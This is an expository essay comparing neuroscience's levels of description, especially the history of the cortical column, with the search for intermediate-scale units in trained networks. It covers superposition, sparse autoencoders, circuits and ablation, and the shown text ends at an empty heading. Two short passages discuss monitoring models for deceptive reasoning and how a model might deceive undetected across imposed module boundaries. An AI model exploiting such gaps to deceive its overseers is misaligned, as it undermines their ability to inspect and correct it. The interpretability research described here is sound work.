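# Levels of description in neuroscience and the search for intermediate-scale units in trained neural networks

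## Brains, trained networks and the scales between them

Neuroscientists describe the brain at many scales, from the contact between two cells up to the whole organ, and much of their everyday vocabulary (cortical columns, visual areas, the language network) refers to the scales in between. Interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, has far fewer words for that middle range. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compared interpretability to anatomy. They wrote that the field had mostly studied "tiny little veins", meaning individual neurons and how they connect, while the best-known structures in anatomy are larger, like the heart or the respiratory system. They asked whether an artificial network has anything like a heart or a brain region.

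The mesoscale is the middle range of sizes. An intermediate unit is a proposed part at that scale, made of many neurons that are supposed to act as one. Researchers still disagree about whether trained networks contain such units, and neuroscientists have had much the same dispute about the brain for decades.

### What an artificial network consists of

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some input numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero:

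a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activations become the inputs of the next layer. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network one example after another, measures the error of the output as a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody assigns functions to particular neurons, so if some end up processing faces and others colour, that specialization came from training.

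Most of today's language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that suits the search for parts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. That list starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. The layers come in pairs. The first layer in each pair is an attention layer, whose attention heads work in parallel to move information from one token's stream to another's. The second is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, made of ordinary neurons that work on one token at a time. After the last pair, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

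The residual stream makes it harder to find a network's parts from its wiring. What an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so layer 40 can use the output of layer 3 directly, and a diagram of connections between neighbouring layers would miss that link. A single coordinate of the stream is also not a natural unit, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

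GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 of these pairs and a stream 12,288 numbers wide. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every number in the stream, which gives GPT-3 about 4.7 million MLP neurons. Heads and layers are larger than neurons, but engineers fixed them before training began, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that they are poor intermediate-scale units, because single heads tend to do several unrelated things and whole layers seem too coarse.

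### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a direction in a layer's activity space that represents one property of the input. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron's axis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation. As the picture rotates, one such neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make the network's connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

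Superposition, the leading explanation for such neurons, is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap a little. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars quite cleanly, and then saw the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*, training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare enough, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

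The pentagon arrangement works only if features that are not neighbours are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so a single feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and negative readings on the other two features. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. The same subtraction then removes both active features and leaves only the inactive one.

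Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. Researchers record a layer's activations x over a great many inputs and train a small auxiliary network on them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns x into a much longer list f of feature strengths. The second rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training lowers the sum of the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² and a penalty on the total of f. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a few directions account for each activation. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The method loses information, though. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations at one point with versions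 rebuilt from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a set of features (or neurons) together with the weights that join them. The standard small example is the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the circuit traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has two steps: Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the same kind of question through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using neurons instead of features, and sorts those neurons into six groups. The "Texas" group has one neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 21. The middle step also affects the answer. For 100 questions of this type, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026)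 reports that suppressing the features for the intermediate state or country made the right answer less probable, and that doubling their activity made it more probable.

So the box marked "Texas" in these diagrams is already a group of features, which a person or a program put together because they seemed to mean the same thing. Some grouping is hard to avoid at scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a dictionary of 13 million features that covered some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although the model had also learned about small coffee shops there. It estimates that the full number of features is at least a hundred times larger, which would be more than a billion, too many for anyone to read one at a time.

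### The scales of the brain

The human brain is usually described at the following levels. The sizes are approximate, and those of the middle levels depend on which definition is used.

| Scale | Rough size | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Under a thousandth of a millimetre | A contact through which one neuron affects another |
| Neuron | Cell body of 0.01 to 0.03 mm, though its fibre can run for a metre | One cell, typically with thousands of synapses |
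| Local circuit or column | About half a millimetre across | Thousands to tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons |
| Area | Millimetres to several centimetres across | A patch of cortex, often with tens of millions of neurons |
| Large-scale network | Spread over much of the brain | Several areas, often far apart, that are active together |
| Whole brain | About 15 cm long | Some 86 billion neurons |

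The lowest levels and the top one have fairly obvious counterparts in an artificial network. Weights correspond to synapses, artificial neurons to neurons, and the full model to the brain. The comparison is loose, since a living neuron is far more complicated than a weighted sum. The three middle levels have no agreed counterpart.

Neuroscientists explain a good deal about the brain at intermediate levels of description. Visual processing, for example, divides into a ventral stream that identifies objects and a dorsal stream that locates them. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists who wrote a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, point out that the neurons of the two streams are similar at the level of the local circuit. Someone who examined only a few cells from each might miss the division. At the next level up, neuroscientists describe separate networks for language, for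 reasoning about other people's minds and for formal problems such as arithmetic.

The ladder sorts things by size, which is only one meaning of "level". The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, for example, distinguish kinds of question rather than sizes.

### Removing a part to see what fails

In both fields, the basic test of a proposed part is to remove it. Neurologists have long studied people with brain damage from strokes or surgery, and experimenters can silence brain tissue in animals for a few minutes. In an artificial network, removal is called ablation or lesioning, and it is exact and reversible. The researcher overwrites the activations of the chosen neurons or directions, runs the model again and records which abilities get worse. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different input.

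When removing a part of a system lowers performance, the drop does not show what the part was doing, and the rest of the system may adjust. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying the same region. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to transformers, where later components partly compensate for a deleted attention head.

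If damage to one part ruins arithmetic but leaves grammar intact, the part might be for arithmetic, or arithmetic might simply be the more fragile ability. The standard way to rule out the second explanation is to look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs ability A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. Fragility alone cannot produce both results. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report a similar pattern. When they ablated the neurons most important for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned well. When they ablated those most important for physical reasoning, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

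### Units found or units drawn

One answer to the question of 2021 is that intermediate units exist but have not yet been found. Voss and colleagues leaned this way. They studied networks with some layers split into separate branches and saw related neurons collect in the same branch. They also found signs of the same grouping in networks without branches, which suggested to them that the branches only made an existing structure visible. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay labeled speculative, Olah (2023) extends the hope to language models. Olah proposes that superposition hides their larger structure, because the best way to limit interference is to overlap features that are largely unrelated, and that the structure should become visible once researchers can separate the features.

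The other answer is that the analyst imposes the units. Clustering methods return clusters from any data, and the analyst often picks the number. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of a small language model into 10, 15 or 20 modules. At 10, one large module covers algorithmic programming. At 20, it has split into several, including one for code analysis and debugging. Both divisions could be real, as a country's provinces and the districts inside them are, but the method alone cannot show which division, if any, matches the network's structure. Learned features have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues stress that a sparse autoencoder's features are not the only possible decomposition of a model's activity, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) adds that without a known right answer, nobody can tell whether the features are genuine or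 artifacts of the geometry.

Researchers have to choose what to examine before they begin, and the rest of the analysis depends on that choice. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis built on the wrong basic parts is "doomed". Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat the choice as a hypothesis and test it against the scales just above and below.

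Whether a model has real parts affects how well it can be inspected. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of the thinking behind dangerous behaviour among the field's aims, and Olah would like to support claims as strong as "a model will never lie". If a model has real parts whose interactions are limited and known, an inspector could examine them one by one, monitor the few that matter, and have some grounds for trusting the rest. If the analyst has imposed the division into parts, finding nothing wrong in the module labelled "deception" is little evidence about the model, because neurons assigned to other modules could produce the same behaviour.

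## What a level of description is

Researchers who ask whether a network has parts at an intermediate level use the word "level" in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), suggests asking three questions whenever someone uses the word: what kind of item the speaker is sorting, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. The answers differ for Marr's levels, levels of mechanism and levels of size, and the differences are easiest to see in a very small network.

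### A network that adds

Consider a hand-built network that adds two-digit numbers. Its inputs are the four digits, which every later layer can read, and its outputs are the digits of the answer. For 47 + 38, the ones digits make s = 7 + 8 = 15. Two ReLU neurons turn this sum into a carry, c:

n₁ = ReLU(s − 9)

n₂ = ReLU(s − 10)

c = n₁ − n₂

When s is 9 or less, both neurons are at zero, so there is no carry. When s is 10 or more, n₁ is 1 larger than n₂, so c is 1. Here n₁ is 6 and n₂ is 5. The ones digit of the answer is s − 10c = 5. The tens digits and the carry make 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A second pair of neurons computes the carry into the hundreds in the same way. That carry is 0, so the answer is 85.

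Other networks could give the same answers. A one-pair network could use the same two carry neurons twice, first for the ones and then for the tens. A lookup network could avoid carrying by using 8,100 neurons, one for each combination of two numbers from 10 to 99. Each neuron would fire only for its own combination, and its outgoing weights would produce the stored answer.

### Marr's levels

Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), distinguished four "nearly independent levels of description" for the nervous system: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the commitment of the algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. The version in common use has three. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who want interpretability researchers to adopt it, illustrate it with a cash register, and the adding networks fit the same scheme:

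- The computational level concerns which function the system computes, and why. All three networks turn two numbers into their sum.
- The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes. The two-pair and one-pair networks use decimal digits and carry, as children learn to do at school. The lookup network retrieves the answer in one step.
- The implementation level concerns the physical components that carry out the steps. Here they are neurons and weights, or the transistors of the chip that runs them.

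What a system computes depends partly on how people use it. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988), in *Computational Neuroscience*, give the example of a slide rule. One can explain mechanically how the slider moves and where the marks line up. To explain why the result is a product, one also has to say that the marks stand for logarithms and that adding the logarithms of two numbers amounts to multiplying the numbers. The adding network could multiply in the same way, without any change inside it. The logarithms of 2 and 3 are about 0.30 and 0.48, so a person who enters 30 and 48 gets 78, and 0.78 is about the logarithm of 6.

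All three of Marr's levels describe the whole system. As Craver points out, the algorithm is neither located inside the computation nor a stage of it. The algorithmic level's position between the other two doesn't mean that it is intermediate in size.

Knowing the algorithm doesn't settle what the medium-sized parts are, either. Column addition needs a carry from the ones and a carry from the tens. In the two-pair network, silencing the ones pair makes the network get 47 + 38 wrong but not 61 + 72, and silencing the tens pair does the reverse, which is a double dissociation. In the one-pair network, silencing the only pair makes the network get both sums wrong. Both networks use the same algorithm, but the first has two separate carry parts and the second has one. Knowing the algorithm is still useful because it gives the researcher a reason to look for a carry.

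### Levels of mechanism

Levels of mechanism do sort parts. In Craver's definition, a part X doing φ is at a lower level than a whole S doing ψ if X's doing φ is a component of S's doing ψ. To be a component, X must lie within S and its activity must contribute to what S does. In our example, S is the two-pair network and ψ is adding. One level down, a pair of neurons produces the carry from the ones. One level below that, each neuron in the pair subtracts a constant from s and sets negative results to zero.

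In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver describe a two-way test for components. A researcher changes the part to see whether the whole behaves differently, then changes what the whole is doing to see whether the part responds. The carry pair passes both halves of the test. Setting both of its neurons to zero during 47 + 38 leaves 7 in the tens place and 15 in the ones place, and changing the problem to 42 + 36 lowers the pair's output from 1 to 0. Anything that passes is a component, but some components fail. The walls around an engine's pistons don't change as it runs, and removing one of two redundant parts may have no effect.

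The carry pair also shows why a level between the neuron and the network might be useful. With both neurons silent, the network fails to carry. With only n₂ silent, the carry becomes 6, and the network produces a hundreds digit of 1, a tens digit of 3 and a ones digit of −45. Someone who removed neurons one at a time would see nonsense and might never guess that the network carries.

The pair is a mechanism because of its organization. Philosophers contrast mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. Craver imagines rearranging the cells of a hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The bust has the same mass, because mass is an aggregate property, but it can't process information. Similarly, the total activity of n₁ and n₂ during 47 + 38 is 11 and would be the same if the two neurons swapped activities,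 but the carry depends on subtracting n₂ from n₁ rather than the reverse.

Levels of this kind are local to one mechanism. Povich and Craver write that it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses, since neither is a component of the other. The number of levels in a system has to be found case by case, and there may be none between the smallest parts and the whole. Povich and Craver give the example of a regular network of simple nodes, which has no nearly separable parts between the nodes and the whole network. The lookup network is much like this. One could sort its 8,100 neurons by first number, second number or answer, but no group would do anything beyond what its members do separately.

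### Levels of size

Churchland and Sejnowski's chart of levels of organization in the nervous system is standard in neuroscience, and Craver treats it as an example of ranking levels by size. One version of the chart, *Levels of Organization*, extends the usual range of brain scales down to molecules and up to the whole central nervous system, at a metre. It also includes maps, at about a centimetre, which are sheets of tissue laid out like the surface they receive signals from, such as the retina.

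Levels can be defined by size, without a theory of what anything does. In Craver's example, puffins and porcupines are on roughly the same level because they are about equally big. In an artificial network, one would count neurons or weights instead of measuring millimetres, and any 40 neurons picked at random would be on the same level as any other 40. The philosopher William Wimsatt made a stronger proposal in 1976, that things are especially regular and predictable at certain sizes and less so at sizes in between. If that held for trained networks, groups of some sizes would be better places to look for units than others. Craver notes that nobody has tested the idea, and that things of very different sizes easily affect each other, as when a five-millimetre louse attaches to a thirteen-metre whale.

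"Mesoscale" refers to size, but in practice it also implies that the units are parts of a larger whole. Dean (2017), in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation*, defines a mesoscale model as one that connects accounts of single cells with accounts of behaviour. For the fly brain, which has 100,000 neurons, Dean plans to divide the recorded neurons into middle-sized groups, which may overlap and are supposed to be working parts of the brain. Dean would then model each group with a small artificial network that has defined inputs and outputs.

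Some philosophers would drop the word "level." Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization: A Deflationary Account*, argues that even Craver's account of levels has fundamental problems, and that scale and composition can replace the concept of levels. This objection hardly affects the search for mesoscale units, because researchers can describe it entirely in those terms, as a search for intermediate-sized things that are made of neurons and help make up the network.

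### Nearly decomposable systems

Deciding which groups of neurons are worth treating as parts requires a criterion beyond scale and composition. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, offered one in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than those between them, which are weak but not zero. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside each room. The temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the building it takes days.

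Four nodes are enough to work this out exactly. A and B form one pair, C and D the other. Each node has a value, such as a temperature, which moves towards the values of the other nodes. The coupling is 1 within a pair and 0.01 between any two nodes of different pairs. For A, this gives:

dA/dt = (B − A) + 0.01(C − A) + 0.01(D − A)

Subtracting the matching equation for B shows how fast the two nodes of a pair come together:

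d(A − B)/dt = −2.02(A − B)

Write M for the average of A and B, and N for the average of C and D. The coupling inside each pair cancels out of the averages, which leaves:

d(M − N)/dt = −0.04(M − N)

Each pair settles about fifty times faster than the whole system. A difference within a pair halves every 0.34 units of time, while the difference between the pairs halves every 17.3 units. If the four nodes start at 80, 40, 20 and 0, after two units of time they are at about 58.4, 57.7, 12.1 and 11.7. From then on, one number per pair describes the system almost as well as four separate numbers.

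The difference between the two members of a pair also has little or no effect on the pair's neighbours. C and D respond only to the sum of A and B, so raising A by 10 and lowering B by 10 doesn't affect them. This is exact because all the couplings between the pairs are equal, and it would hold approximately if they were weak but unequal. An observer who wants to predict C and D can therefore treat A and B as one thing.

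As the coupling between the pairs grows, this stops working. With a coupling of ε, the rates are 2 + 2ε within pairs and 4ε between them:

| Coupling between pairs | Rate within a pair | Rate between pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When the coupling reaches 1, every node has the same link to every other, so A and C make as good a pair as A and B. The pairs gradually become less distinct as the coupling approaches 1, with no sharp transition, so anyone who calls them units has to say how large a ratio is large enough. This is one reason researchers need explicit criteria for deciding whether a unit is real.

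Simon also gave a reason to expect systems like this, in a parable that Povich and Craver retell. Two watchmakers keep getting interrupted. Tempus builds each watch in one go and loses everything at every interruption. Hora builds stable components first and loses only the component in progress, so Hora's business thrives. Critics have objected that evolution doesn't assemble organisms component by component. Povich and Craver reply that the point is about stability, since separable parts can be damaged and repaired without disturbing the rest. The argument less clearly applies to trained networks, where each step of training can adjust all the weights at once.

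Near-decomposability is harder to apply to non-linear systems, in which small differences can have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises this objection to Simon's 1962 account, arguing that it becomes doubtful whether anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems. The adding network has the same problem on a small scale. Changing 49 + 50 to 49 + 51 changes every digit of the answer. Counting connections would make the network's ones and tens columns look far more independent than they are, because only a single 0 or 1 passes between them, yet 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so cutting that link would spoil almost half of all sums.

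These networks also don't settle over time as temperatures do. A signal usually goes through the layers once, so there are no rates of relaxation to compare. Simon's comparison of strong influence inside a group with weak influence across its boundary still applies, but researchers have to choose how to measure influence.

### Anatomy without space

Brain anatomists can start from physical location. Dean's plan requires the coordinates of every neuron and synapse, and Dean says that a table of which neurons connect to which is not enough. An ordinary artificial network has only such a table, with the weights filled in.

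The neurons in a layer have an order in the computer's memory, but the order means nothing. Write a layer and the step that reads from it as:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b)

Each neuron has a row of W₁, an entry in b and a column of W₂. Moving all three to a new position together leaves y the same for every input. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, and they all compute the same function. So even if neurons 17 and 18 do related things, their being next to each other is no evidence that they belong together. Attention heads within a layer can be reordered in the same way.

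The sizes of a network's weights are also partly arbitrary. Because ReLU only cuts off negative values, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Methods that group neurons by connection strength must first correct for this, or the groups may reflect the choice of scale.

The anatomy that remains after all this consists of relations: which neurons take input from which, how much they affect one another after a correction for scale, and how deep in the network they sit. Depth is a real direction, since within one pass, layer 3 can affect layer 40 but not the reverse. Image networks keep a little more anatomy because they apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so a neuron's position can correspond to a place in the image. He and colleagues also point to experiments that give neurons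 positions in three-dimensional space and make the distances between them matter, in order to study how networks organize their computations there.

Even in the brain, a part doesn't need a neatly bounded location. Craver's example is the synapse, which consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them. These count as one part because together they pass on a chemical signal. A unit in an artificial network would likewise have to be grouped by what its neurons do, and it could include neurons from several layers.

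Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the architecture that programmers specify before training from the structure that a network learns. The boundaries of layers and heads are part of the architecture. A layer or a head may or may not also be a working part of the learned structure.

### Levels in interpretability research

He and colleagues use Marr's levels mainly to distinguish kinds of claims. A computational claim might be that a language model completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim might be that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the verb form. An implementation claim might be that a particular set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, and He and colleagues would like researchers to state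 in every study which kind they are making.

Their longer example is deception. At the computational level, researchers would have to define deception in a model and establish when it occurs. They would then ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and finally which components carry this out. He et al. think the field has concentrated on implementation and neglected the first of these tasks. The complaint is fair, because someone who looks for "deception neurons" without knowing when the model deceives has no good way to tell whether the search has succeeded.

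The framework offers little guidance, though, on how to divide a system into parts. He et al. list neurons, attention heads, weights and whole layers as possible parts of an artificial network, and everything from pieces of cells to brain areas as possible parts of a brain. All of these fall under implementation, which therefore covers parts of every size. Sparse autoencoders count as tools for the algorithmic level, so a group of neurons and a group of learned features belong to different levels even if both are proposals for the same middle-sized part. This is because Marr's levels classify questions rather than parts. All three questions apply to the carry pair alone: it computes whether s is at least 10, it does so by subtracting one cut-off sum from another, and it consists of two neurons. These answers assume that somebody has already picked out the pair.

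Kästner and Crook apply Craver's account of nested mechanisms to trained networks and recommend studying them much as biologists study organisms. Researchers break a behaviour down into sub-functions, look for the part that performs each one, and repeat the procedure inside that part. The parts need not be neurons or layers, and Kästner and Crook expect many of them to be circuits or subspaces, which nobody specified in advance.

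Their main case is the curve detector circuit in InceptionV1, the image classifier whose curve neurons Olah and colleagues described. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 learned parameters. The investigators grouped its neurons into families by what they respond to, then traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors. They found that simple edge filters feed neurons that detect rough lines, which feed neurons that detect lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. One of the investigators then used this description to set the weights of a copy of the circuit by hand, and the copy responded to test images much as the original did.

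The families are intermediate units in the modest sense that the description treats each one as a single step. The hand-made copy is good evidence that the description captures how a network can detect curves. It is weaker evidence about the circuit's boundaries, because the copy could work just as well if the original neurons also took part in many other circuits. To find out how separate the circuit is, one would have to measure how much it and the rest of InceptionV1 influence each other.

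In 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed testing a choice of parts against the neighbouring scales, a check that is closer to Craver's levels than to Marr's. For the carry pair, this would mean checking one scale down that the difference between n₁ and n₂ equals the carry, and one scale up that the whole network makes errors only on sums that need a carry.

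## The cortical column as a proposed unit of the brain

For several decades, many neuroscientists thought the cortical column was an intermediate unit of the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is about two millimetres thick and has six layers. A column is a vertical band of neurons that runs through these layers, and its neurons respond to similar things. By 1980, leading researchers regarded the column as the basic building block of the cortex in all mammals. This view has not held up, although the recordings that led to it remain sound.

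### What Mountcastle recorded

In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle lowered fine electrodes into the touch area of a cat's cortex, recording one neuron after another along the way. Haueis (2016) recounts in *The life of the cortical column* that the results depended on the electrode's angle. When it went straight down, nearly all the neurons along its path responded to the same patch of the body and the same kind of stimulation, such as pressure on the skin or joint rotation. When it went in at 45 degrees, the patch of the body shifted gradually. Neurons in neighbouring vertical tracks often responded to different kinds of stimulation. Mountcastle concluded in 1957 that the neurons formed columns at most half a millimetre wide.

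Nobody had seen a column, though. Anatomists mostly thought of the cortex in terms of its horizontal layers, and Mountcastle's co-workers asked not to be named as authors. The group couldn't find most of the electrode tracks in slices of the cats' brains. Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell repeated the work in macaques and reconstructed some of the tracks. Responses changed about every half millimetre, but they saw no borders in the tissue at those places.

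### Orientation, eyes and the hypercolumn

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied Mountcastle's approach to the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They had spent hours showing spots to a cat, with little effect, when a neuron began firing rapidly as they inserted a glass slide. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, explains that the slide's edge had cast a faint straight shadow on the retina. The neuron responded to a line, but only within a narrow range of orientations.

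Neurons above and below one another in the cortex prefer the same orientation. Hubel and Wiesel recorded 53 successive orientations along a slanting track through the cortex of a spider monkey. The preferred orientation turned by about 10 degrees for every 0.05 mm that the electrode advanced. At that rate, a full set of orientations, covering 180 degrees, takes 0.9 mm of track. Since the track ran at about 45 degrees to the surface, this corresponds to roughly 0.64 mm along the cortex.

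Hubel and Wiesel found a second pattern, called ocular dominance, in which the eye with the stronger effect on neurons switched about every half millimetre along the cortex. This pattern did have a visible anatomical basis. After the researchers injected a radioactive substance into one eye of a monkey, it spread to V1 and marked alternating stripes in layer 4, where signals from the eyes arrive. "Column" was already a poor word by then, because both patterns looked like slabs or stripes from above rather than round pillars.

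The "ice-cube model" combined the two patterns, with slabs for different orientations crossing the slabs for the two eyes at right angles. A block of about 2 × 2 mm, called a hypercolumn, contains every orientation for both eyes, so it has the cells needed to analyse the basic visual features in one small region of the scene. Hubel and Wiesel shared the 1981 Nobel Prize, and their diagram still appears in textbooks.

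### From a pattern to a building block

The column became a building block only once researchers had accepted a good deal more than the recordings. Haueis (2020), in *The Death of the Cortical Column*, identifies three commitments:

- Columns have discrete anatomical boundaries.
- The neurons in a column respond uniformly to one type of stimulus, and responses change abruptly from one column to the next.
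- Every column performs the same intrinsic computation, whatever its input. Across species, the number of columns changes but their size stays the same.

Mountcastle relied partly on development to extend these claims from a few sensory areas to the whole cortex. In a fetus, new neurons migrate outwards in vertical bands, and Mountcastle identified these with minicolumns, bands 0.03 to 0.05 mm wide in the adult cortex. Another argument was based on barrels, clusters of neurons in the touch cortex of rodents. Each barrel responds to one whisker and has a visible wall around it, so barrels looked like columns with clear edges.

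Both arguments are weak. Neurons that migrated together don't necessarily work together in the adult. Barrels reflect the layout of the animal's body. The star-nosed mole has stripes in a star pattern where a mouse has barrels, because the mole's nose is star-shaped.

### The missing borders

Hubel and Wiesel called the borders between hypercolumns "arbitrary". If the preferred orientation turns steadily and repeats every 0.64 mm, any stretch of that length contains every orientation, whether it starts at vertical or at 37 degrees. Measuring the repeat therefore gives the size of a hypercolumn but doesn't determine which neurons belong to it.

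For a while, a stain for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase seemed to provide the missing landmarks. It reveals a regular pattern of blobs in V1, each about 0.2 mm wide. The blobs appeared to lie at the centres of the ocular dominance stripes, so researchers assigned four to each hypercolumn. But the blobs have vague edges and often run into one another, and their relation to the stripes varies between species. Livingstone and Hubel found that neurons in the blobs were sensitive to colour, while those between the blobs were sensitive to orientation. By 1988 they described the two groups as parts of separate pathways through several visual areas and no longer called them columns.

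Mountcastle's answer to the missing borders was the minicolumn. Minicolumns were supposed to be distinct because their neurons connected much more strongly up and down than sideways, which is essentially Simon's criterion of near-decomposability. Mountcastle could also point to a 1955 experiment in which Roger Sperry cut vertically through the visual cortex of cats without seriously harming their vision, which suggested that the sideways connections didn't matter much.

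Later measurements contradicted the claim about connections. Da Costa and Martin (2010), in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, cite an estimate that 92% of the synaptic contacts within a minicolumn come from neurons more than 0.1 mm away, or at least two minicolumn widths. They also cite a study of mouse cortex in which neurons in the same vertical bundle were no more likely to be connected to each other than to neurons in adjacent bundles. This second result is like a coupling of 1 between the pairs in the example with two pairs of nodes, where one grouping is as good as another.

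The connections do follow a pattern, however. Within about half a millimetre, an orientation-selective neuron in V1 connects to neurons of all orientation preferences. Beyond that, its axon (the fibre that carries its output) mostly reaches patches with a preference similar to its own. Neurons with related functions are therefore linked in scattered groups. Such a group might still be a unit, even though it isn't a single block of tissue.

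### Gradual changes and mixed neighbours

George's recording, one of the best-known pieces of evidence for orientation columns, is hard to reconcile with abrupt changes in preferred orientation. Hubel once calculated the correlation between electrode position and preferred orientation along one of the smooth stretches and got 0.998, almost a perfect straight line. Jumps of 45 to 90 degrees did occur, but Hubel considered them exceptional. For years Hubel and Wiesel had thought such regular sequences were rare, and Hubel suspected they had made too few slanting tracks to see more of them. An electrode that picks up neurons only every 0.1 mm would also show a steady rotation as a series of 20-degree steps. Many researchers now speak of orientation maps instead of orientation columns.

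Results from other areas fit the column even less well. The visual area MT contains many neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion. When Albright, Desimone and Gross recorded from it in 1984, the sequences of preferred directions ranged from perfectly regular to chaotic. They couldn't detect discrete changes, so they fitted straight lines to the data and used the slopes to estimate a column size. Haueis takes this as a sign that the concept helped little in MT. The method would have produced a size even if there had been no columns, because a slope measures only how fast the preference changes.

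In 1999, DeAngelis and Newsome examined how MT neurons respond to disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that helps people see depth. Neurons with strong disparity preferences formed irregular patches surrounded by neurons with weak ones. DeAngelis and Newsome still drew the result in the style of the ice-cube model, with sharp borders between directions of motion, but warned that the borders "should not be taken literally".

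In the primary auditory cortex, researchers had sorted columns by how their neurons combine signals from the two ears. A 1983 study of cats found neurons in the same column that combined these signals differently, and others that fitted neither of the accepted types. In 2000, a team recorded from awake macaques and found responses to both ears that spread far beyond the supposed columns. The team argued that anaesthetics suppress some sustained responses, so recording from anaesthetized animals may have made the auditory cortex look more columnar than it is.

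Even in V1, whether a column is uniform depends on which property researchers measure. Neighbouring neurons may share an orientation and a preferred eye but differ in the direction of motion they prefer or how sharply they respond to disparity. Some defenders of the column accept this, and *Columnar connectome* describes a column's neurons as sharing a functional preference without being functionally identical. That description fits many recordings reasonably well, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one of uniform responses and abrupt changes.

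### Animals without columns

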